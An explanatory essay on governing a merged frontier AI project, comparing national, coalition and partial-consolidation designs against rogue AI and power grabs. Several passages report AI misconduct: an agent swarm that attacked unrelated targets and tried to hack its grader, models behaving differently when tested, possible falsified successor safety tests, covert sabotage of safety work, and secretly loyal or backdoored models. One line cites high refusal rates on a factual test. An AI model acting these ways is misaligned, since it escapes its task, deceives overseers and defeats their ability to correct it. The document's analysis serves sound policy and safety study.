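# Governing a merged AI project: designs that guard against both rogue AI and power grabs

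## The two dangers and what a merged project is

In a consolidated AI project, one or a few bodies do all or much of the world's frontier AI development in place of many competitors. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Many proposals for such a project anticipate artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work people do, though authors define the threshold differently. Some proposals would have a government take over the leading companies in its territory, while others would have a group of states found a joint laboratory by treaty.

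People who favour a merger mostly fear rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop. Their critics mostly fear a power grab, in which a person, company or government uses its control of advanced AI to take power without legitimate consent. Anyone designing a merged project has to guard against both, and some of the obvious precautions against one make the other more likely.

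### How developers make a frontier model

The main raw material is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. They measure it in operations (FLOP) or in chips. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process huge collections of text, images and code for weeks or months, while the training software gradually adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions about the data. Once training ends, the weights determine how well the model performs. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 independent experts helped to write.

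Engineers call this first stage pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, it took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely heavily on later stages, in which the model practises reasoning through problems or learns from data that other models generated. A treaty that counted only pre-training operations would miss part of what makes a model capable.

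In the last stage, deployment, the developer loads the weights onto chips and lets people, often its own staff, give the model work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), by August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) were doing research and engineering at the AI company Anthropic at any one time. A dangerous model can therefore do harm before the public knows it exists.

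Most of the power lies in the weights, because they are the product of expensive training and embody the compute, data and algorithmic refinements that went into it. A thief who copied them could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it, according to a 2024 report by RAND, an American policy institute, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The RAND team identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, with attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

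A thief who steals a model's weights still needs enough chips to run it, and the weights don't contain the know-how for building the next model. RAND researchers have since studied that know-how separately. Developers can lock weights on a few secured servers, but algorithmic insights are in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. So a merged project that guards its servers perfectly may still lose its methods when an engineer changes jobs.

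### Rogue AI

Developers cannot yet reliably make a model pursue the aims they intend. When a model pursues other aims, researchers call it misaligned. Testing before deployment may miss such a model, because models have become better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research point to a recent case in which standard evaluations could not tell ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

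The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear path back. Its evidence stopped before December 2025, and events in 2026 have made that assessment look outdated. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, so his account calls for some caution, but he also admits to similar, milder incidents at Anthropic. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that a swarm just as misaligned and more capable could take over much of the internet within six to twelve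 months of the essay's publication in September.

Competition makes this worse. A developer that spends another month on testing bears the whole delay and gives its rivals a month to gain ground, while everybody benefits from the safer model. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and every country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Their account of the pressure deserves weight because they do the work, but it cannot show how much testing anyone has actually skipped.

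Competition also pushes people out of the development process. The slowest stage of a research process limits its speed, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If AI does a share *p* of the work almost instantly, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). The process runs ten times as fast when people do a tenth of the work, and twenty times as fast when they do a twentieth. Each human check that a company removes therefore adds more speed than the one before, so the company gives up the most speed by keeping the last few.

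Pistillo and colleagues call this gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents "handoff". According to the figures they collect from Anthropic, agents led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the broad direction and approve the big decisions. If a misaligned agent could influence its successor's training, or falsify the successor's safety tests, it could pass its aims on to a more capable system. Nobody has yet observed a full cycle of this, but the individual steps no longer look far-fetched.

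Theft adds more places where things can go wrong. A developer can withdraw its own model, retrain it or cut off a user, but it can do none of this to a stolen copy on someone else's chips. The new owner can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing control of it, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10 per cent for five holders and 18 per cent for ten. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and it is surely too low for thieves.

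The risk of theft also intensifies the race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that a leader has to discount its lead to account for the chance that a rival steals its model weights. A leader that feels less far ahead has less time to spend on caution.

### Power grabs

Anyone who wanted to seize a country has always needed many other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak. Advanced AI could remove that need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, might use it to seize power.

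One route to a power grab uses AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. "Loyal" here means only that the systems follow that person's instructions ahead of the law or anyone else's. A head of government or a military commander could replace human staff with such systems one department at a time, perhaps with good arguments about cost, until nobody is left in the chain of command who might refuse an illegal order.

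Another route uses hidden loyalties. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this. In the simplest kind, the model performs a fixed action when it meets a fixed trigger. In the most worrying kind, it assesses each situation and decides when and how to act. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup for the person who had them built. This route suits the head of an AI project particularly well, because the army, the police and the tax office may all rely on that project's models.

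Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are feasible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that researchers can already train simple versions into models with public weights, and that auditors who see only the models' inputs and outputs fail to detect them. It also cites a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far from a coup and may not have been intended, but it shows that a widely used model can favour one person's views without its users being told. Outside audits are the usual proposed remedy.

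The remaining route, exclusive access, requires no loyalty from the model beyond ordinary obedience. A few senior people keep the most capable system to themselves, while everyone else gets something weaker or nothing. They use it for weapons, hacking, strategy and persuasion until their advantage is too great for anyone to resist. Competition gives a commercial developer a reason to sell its best model, since customers will otherwise go elsewhere, but Forethought notes that a project without rivals lacks this reason.

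These routes can combine. An official with exclusive access could use the model to write hidden loyalties into the systems the project supplies to the army. A power grab can also lead to rogue AI. One comment posted under *AI-Enabled Coups* on the discussion forum LessWrong argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power, and can't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI is misaligned, the plotter has already done most of what it needed to take power itself. This seems right, so a designer cannot treat protection against power grabs as an optional extra to add once the AI is safe.

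### When one remedy feeds the other danger

If a project moved every copy of its weights to a single secret site, with a few hundred vetted staff and no connection to outside networks, spies would have one perimeter to breach instead of five. An AI system that tried to copy itself out would have few ways to do it, and if it misbehaved, the staff could cut the power to the only building where it runs. This arrangement clearly reduces the risks of rogue AI and theft, though so valuable a target would also attract more determined attackers.

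Whoever commands the guards can take all frontier AI by seizing one building. No engineers at rival companies can notice an odd training run, the staff are sworn to secrecy, and few outsiders know where to send the police. Spreading copies of the AI over five countries would make capture much harder, but it would also give thieves five targets and a rogue system five places to run.

### The range of arrangements

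As of December 2026, no merged AI project exists. Three competing American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models. Chinese companies publish the best models whose weights anyone can download, and these are some months behind. A single national project is still only a proposal. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for one in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had opposed the idea in June.

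There are several options between today's competition and a single project for the whole world. The mildest form of merging is partial consolidation, in which developers stay separate but share some inputs, such as safety research, security work or compute.

| Arrangement | Who trains frontier models | Who could order a halt | Who is best placed to seize control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many regulated companies | Each company, under common rules | Each company for its own models; a regulator for those in its country | A company's leadership, or a government that controls the regulator |
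| Partial consolidation | Separate companies with some shared inputs | The same, plus whoever can withhold a shared input | The same, plus whoever runs the shared compute or security |
| One national project | One body under one government | That government or the project's director | The head of government or the director |
| Coalition project | One body that several states own | The member states, under their voting rules | The state where the data centres stand, or the strongest member |
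| Worldwide project | One body open to all states | The members or a council they elect | The state where the data centres stand, or the body's own leadership |

Real proposals often combine features from more than one row of the table. Forethought describes a central project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The same note also suggests keeping several projects but requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is closer to the top of the table. The companies remain separate, outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as an employee, and legislation limits how fast the companies may advance.

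An arrangement's name therefore settles little. A coalition project whose members have no access to the data centre may in practice be a national project. We can better judge any row, or any mixture of rows, by two questions about its design.

A merged project can halt a dangerous system only if someone notices the danger in time, has the authority to act on it, and can reach every running copy and the stored weights.

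Another test of a design is whether any one party can use the project against the others. The parties include the state that hosts the site, the largest funder, the director, and the engineers who train the models and could secretly build something into them. A design that lets one official stop everything at once makes it easy to halt a dangerous system, but that official can also shut down everyone else's work. If every member must agree before anything stops, no single member can use a shutdown against the rest, but any one of them can keep a dangerous system running.

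## Deciding whether one project is safer than several

A 2024 Forethought note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, compares a single Western project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security. Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", though they hold this view loosely and say that nobody should feel very confident of the opposite.

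### Racing

If the West had only one project, its staff could spend an extra month on a safety test without losing customers to another American company. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project may still race each other, and a government could slow several companies through regulation. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests starting with domestic rules on when developers may build AIs above a set capability level, which would leave the companies separate.

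Some competition also helps safety, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this story, and he grants that the commercial race to the bottom is also real.

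A single Western project would still be racing China. The size of the American lead matters most, since a developer that is far ahead has less reason to hurry. Pooling all Western chips could therefore reduce racing by speeding the project up early on, which would let it go slowly later. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the Western project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow the Western project.

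Leaders who founded a project to beat China would also find it politically hard to justify a pause when one mattered most. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might even tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson base their verdict mainly on the risk of concentrated power. A merged project would have more resources than any company has today, and no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also be closer to the government, because the President can involve himself much more deeply in one project than in five.

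Besides letting companies adapt and sell its models, the project could try to limit this by publishing what its systems can do and accepting a ban on political lobbying and on investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson consider all of these weaker than competition because they are only policies, which the project's leaders may be able to change. The authors had seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its checks once it held huge power.

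Hadshar and Davidson don't accept that AI development will end up in one project anyway, which some people give as a reason to build a good one early. Rising training costs push towards fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. If one project pulled far ahead, regulators could also restrain it by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

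### Information security

A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. However, it would be a more valuable target, so it would attract stronger attacks, and these might come sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project would also employ more people in more buildings, which would give spies more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure several companies instead, by protecting them itself or by imposing strict standards. They expect merging to improve security more against less skilled thieves than against China, which has the most skill and would have even more reason to try.

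Critics replied that thieves need to break into only the weakest project. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a merged project. An attacker targeting three separate companies has to split its effort, so suppose its chance falls to 33 per cent for each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. Each company would have to hold the attacker's chance to about 21 per cent for the three together to be as secure as the merged project.

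These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three attacks succeed or fail independently and that every theft is equally bad. A thief who steals from a company far behind the leader gets a much weaker model. But the further the others fall behind, the less they can check the leader's power, and providing that check was the reason for having several projects. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why a government couldn't secure several companies, though they concede that they are not security experts.

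### More gambles, and how dangerous each one is

Even if projects don't race each other, more projects mean more attempts at building AGI, and each attempt might produce a misaligned system. Critics who make this argument believe that destroying is easier than protecting. If so, an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one may not be able to protect anyone from it, and the safest course is to make as few attempts as possible.

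In reply, the authors said that one responsible project could also make the others safer. It might find a reliable method of alignment, or prove by experiment that standard training produces AIs that scheme for power, and every developer would then have to take notice. The authors would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

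The critics doubted that companies would hand such valuable secrets to competitors, and argued that a regulator strict enough to stop the careless ones would amount to centralisation anyway. The authors disagreed, because under such a regulator no single project would have sole control of the technology. But they allowed that the critics' case could become the stronger one once AI could design world-ending weapons. This is a reason to merge late, if at all, but a late merger would probably be rushed unless somebody had designed it in advance.

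Much of the disagreement is about how likely an AI takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent and admit that they have not modelled the trade-off. Suppose merging cuts the risk of takeover by a third, adds five percentage points to the risk of a power grab, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the initial risk of takeover at 9 per cent should keep the projects separate, because merging would lower that risk by only three points, but an initial risk of 45 per cent would fall by fifteen points, enough to justify merging.

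### A coalition against the alternatives

The philosopher William MacAskill is more favourable to merging in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He considers a project sponsored and overseen by several democratic governments, including the US government, and compares it with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Where the coalition does better | Where it does worse |
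|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | It constrains each member, has more legitimacy and may have a larger lead | It is more bureaucratic, and more parties have secrets to protect |
| Private companies under regulation | It reduces racing, leaves more time for safety and may be more secure | It concentrates power and may innovate less |
| A UN-led global project | It is more feasible and makes fewer concessions to authoritarian states | It has less legitimacy and is less likely to include China |

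MacAskill tentatively ranks the coalition first among the feasible options. He expects its members to insist on checks and balances, because each will fear that the others could disempower it. He also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a group of them is safer than one picked at random. But his plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, which weakens these protections.

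MacAskill and his Forethought colleagues Hadshar and Davidson disagree less than their verdicts suggest, because they compare different options. Hadshar and Davidson compare a single, mostly American project with several companies. MacAskill's coalition looks best when the alternative is a US-only project. When the alternative is well-regulated companies, he too worries about concentrated power. For him, the main attraction of a monopoly is breathing space, and he thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

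### How much time a lead buys

Anthropic provided a small test of this in November 2026, when it delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to work such as alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

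Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The figure is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when training starts.

Waiting before using each new model for AI research has a larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence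 by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research continues during the wait because staff keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

A single project might still be able to pause despite the figure of 2 to 3 days, because Lifland modelled a delay to only one step of the work, at one company, while its research continued. The director of a merged project could stop the research too, and no domestic rival would use the time to overtake. But a director who postponed only the next training run would probably gain very little. The authority to pause has to cover the chips that researchers use for experiments and the internal use of new models if it is to be of much use.

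Foreign developers also limit how long a merged project could pause. If Amodei's range is right, a Western monopoly could pause for 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up, or less if they stole its weights. MacAskill would welcome a pause that long. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he wants to negotiate with China. The value of each month also depends on the speed of takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect developers to automate AI research in 2027 unless they deliberately slow down.

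Anthropic's delay is also some evidence that a company can slow down a little without merging. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face incident had forced his company to pause training as well. It is harder to tell how much the companies gave up by pausing. One reader of Amodei's announcement wondered whether Anthropic was simply between training runs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs predictable, verifiable pacing across all the frontier companies instead of ad hoc decisions.

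### What the race models assume

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each of *n* teams picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning, and the winner's safety level determines the chance that everyone escapes disaster. Each team therefore has a reason to cut safety a little more than the others.

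*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) offers a later model of why fear of a shared disaster may not restrain anyone. The winner pays *I* to launch an AGI of value *V*, which is safe with probability *p*. The follower still gets a share *S* of the value, and each loses *D* in a disaster.

- Leader's payoff: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Follower's payoff: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

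Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2*S*)*pV* − *I*, so *D* cancels out. The disaster would hurt both developers equally, so neither protects itself by letting the other go first. A developer without rivals would compare launching with waiting, and then *D* would count in full. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a related model and acknowledges that assuming two identical racers is a weakness of this approach.

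Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much each extra competitor matters. Every lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, and arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

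*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *π* the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* a measure of how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With three labs and Gan's values the threshold is 8.3 per cent a month. A common rule that binds every lab lowers it to *r*, or 0.25 per cent.

| Arrangement in Gan's model | Months to get through takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
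|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

If one of the three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule and the other two remain free to race, the risk falls only to 57 per cent.

Gan took the 75 per cent from an AI Futures Project scenario and fitted the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The percentages are therefore illustrative, and the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The model also leaves out foreign rivals. A Western project with China a year behind it is closer to the row with the 12-month limit, where the chance of catastrophe is still 47 per cent.

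With *N* = 1, the formula also gives *r*, the same as under the common rule. In this model, then, a monopoly is no safer than separate companies under a speed limit that none of them can escape. Gan counts only misalignment as a catastrophe, so the results don't include the monopoly's greater risk of a power grab.

Separate developers may sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back, and if it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their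 newest systems, because one firm can build a lead before the other responds. Inspectors inside each company might therefore achieve part of what a merger is meant to achieve.

### When merging helps

The case for one project over several regulated ones is strongest when these conditions hold:

- Governments cannot make separate companies obey a common speed limit.
- The project includes every developer near the frontier, or its lead over the nearest outsider is longer than the pauses it may need.
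- Foreign rivals are unlikely to respond by merging and speeding up themselves.
- The people who can order a pause can stop research and the internal use of new models as well as large training runs.
- The merged project is harder to rob than the weakest of the separate companies would be, even after attackers concentrate on it.
- The expected reduction in takeover risk is larger than the added risk of a power grab, weighted by how bad each would be.
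- People outside the project's leadership hold checks that the leaders cannot remove, and hold them before the project gains a decisive lead.

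## Merging only part: shared safety research and pooled computing

Partial consolidation gives developers some of the benefits of a merger while they remain separate companies. The table lists versions from the loosest to one close to a full merger.

| What developers share | What stays competitive | Danger it mainly reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security research | Models, chips, products and release dates | Rogue AI and theft, because precautions become cheaper | Any developer can ignore the results and keep racing |
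| Tests of each other's models, and incident alerts | Training and release decisions | Rogue AI and hidden loyalties that a developer's own tests missed | Nobody outside the company can order a halt |
| Compute | What each member trains on its share | Power grabs that depend on a few owners controlling most chips | The pool may create one more racing developer |
| Pre-training of a single base model | Further training, products and prices | Racing over pre-training, and a monopoly over products | Whoever controls the pre-training body has the best model first |

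### Safety and security research

Safety research is the obvious thing to share first because it is expensive to produce but easy to copy. The policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project today, which may not be the one with the most capable model.

The companies already have an industry association for frontier AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs. In March 2025 its members announced an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. But the Forum cannot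 make a member adopt a safety method or delay a model.

Rivals hesitate to cooperate on safety research partly because some of it also makes models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) groups the risks of cooperation into four kinds. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

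Bucknall and colleagues also give a precedent for sharing safely. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. The researchers look for areas of AI safety with the same properties.

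| Area | Example | Main risk | How partners could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and security, or a partner hides a backdoor | Check only agreed facts, and develop the tools in the open |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country steers the standard to its own advantage | Write down what all sides already know |
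| Infrastructure | Testing software or a shared research cluster | A partner uses the chips to build more capable AI | Build safeguards and monitoring into the cluster |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also improve it | Work on the reliability of tests and on less sensitive subjects |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, but don't rule out the others. They are writing about states, but most of their judgement also applies to companies, which have training methods to protect rather than military secrets.

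The best-known case of safety research that also speeds up AI development is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. The technique makes models follow instructions more reliably, which improves safety but also helps sell products. Whether sharing such a method is worthwhile depends on how much it speeds up safety work compared with how much sooner it brings dangerous models. Suppose the remaining safety work would take 36 months and a dangerously capable model is 24 months away, leaving a 12-month period of danger. If sharing saves 12 months of safety work and brings the model forward by 3, that period shrinks to 3 months. If it brings the model forward by 15 months instead, the period grows to 15. These figures are invented, and nobody can forecast the real ones well, but the example gives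 a reason to start with work that has little commercial use, such as securing model weights and proving what a data centre is doing.

A shared programme also creates shared blind spots. If five companies adopt the same flawed monitor, all five will miss the same misbehaviour. The problem could get worse if AI does the research. A misaligned model might covertly do poor safety work, and a joint programme that relied on it alone would pass the poor results to every member. It would be wiser to use models from several developers and regularly test them on problems whose answers the researchers already know.

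### Mutual testing and incident alerts

A company that tests its own model may overlook problems that a competitor would be glad to find. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse, though OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while o3 and the smaller o4-mini answered more questions but made more mistakes.

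The exchange showed that competitors could test each other's models and publish embarrassing results. But customers were already using the models, so the tests could not delay a release. Neither company handed over its weights, and each company's access depended on the other's goodwill. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

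Governments have tested models together too. British and American institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a wider network of government AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran a pilot exercise using testing software from two of its members. Common software makes results easier to compare across countries. The network is a forum for technical cooperation and cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

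Nobody has a reliable way to learn from incidents either. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials considered the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident too minor for the state's mandatory reporting rule. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot in October to help countries and companies learn from each other's failures (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

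France hosted a larger attempt on 9 November, and the text is in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration remained open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but left out Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

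The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to build ways to stop the models they run, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. This promise is the most useful one for guarding against rogue AI, because a model can do harm before its release. The promise to support outside testing is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also recognised the value of sharing timely information about incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

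*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks effective enforcement. A developer that discovers its model is dangerous could therefore decide alone what to do and still keep every promise in the declaration. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

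Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more permanent body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That would leave out an important part of the model, because FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A private body without such a supervisor could set useful standards, but its largest members could also write rules that suit them.

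### Pooled compute

Europe has the largest public computing pools. The EU and more than thirty countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which co-owns JUPITER in Germany (about 24,000 AI chips), Leonardo in Italy (nearly 14,000) and LUMI in Finland (nearly 12,000). In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

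The Swiss language model Apertus gives a sense of what these numbers mean. Swiss public institutions trained it on Alps, a national supercomputer with about 10,000 AI chips. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A JUPITER-class chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate, all of JUPITER could repeat the run in about eight days. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips could do over fifty times as much computing as the run required in 100 days. A public pool divides its time among many universities and companies, so none of them gets close to the full machine. To support a frontier model, a pool would have to reserve most of its capacity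 for one project, and its members would have to agree on which project to choose.

Developers and cloud companies have also pooled chips to run a finished model. *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, describes a coalition that answers people's queries to Apertus on machines in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia. The partners include Amazon Web Services and the Swiss and Australian national computing centres. This pooling was much easier to arrange than joint training, since one partner can drop out without disrupting the others' work. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan take the coalition as evidence that a small group of middle powers could jointly own compute, data and models within 36 months. The coalition is weak evidence for this, because serving a public model requires far less trust than training a secret one.

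Pooled computing protects against a power grab mainly by giving states and companies another source of compute if a dominant supplier cuts them off. The pool's operator also gains some control over safety, since it can refuse chips to a member that skips a required test. That control is weaker when the member has alternatives, so a company that keeps 95 per cent of its compute outside the pool can leave rather than run the test.

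A public pool can also make racing worse if middle powers use theirs to build a frontier model, because that adds a competitor. In Gan's model of the race, adding a third lab made catastrophe considerably more likely. A pool reserved for safety work would avoid most of this risk. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an international research cluster that could also be used to test ways of verifying how members use compute. The cluster would need good monitoring, because the same chips can train more capable models.

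### One base model for competing companies

A proposal made in the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's note goes much further. A single Western body, the Pre-Training Project, would train base models, test them for catastrophic risks and do only the further training that this work requires. More than five private companies would adapt the models to particular uses, build products and sell access. Only the project could increase effective pre-training compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

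In principle, this reduces racing without giving one body the whole AI market. The law would bar the project from all other business, so it could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. The companies would still compete for customers, and their experts would have a motive to expose defects in the base model. The proposal leaves open whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power this way.

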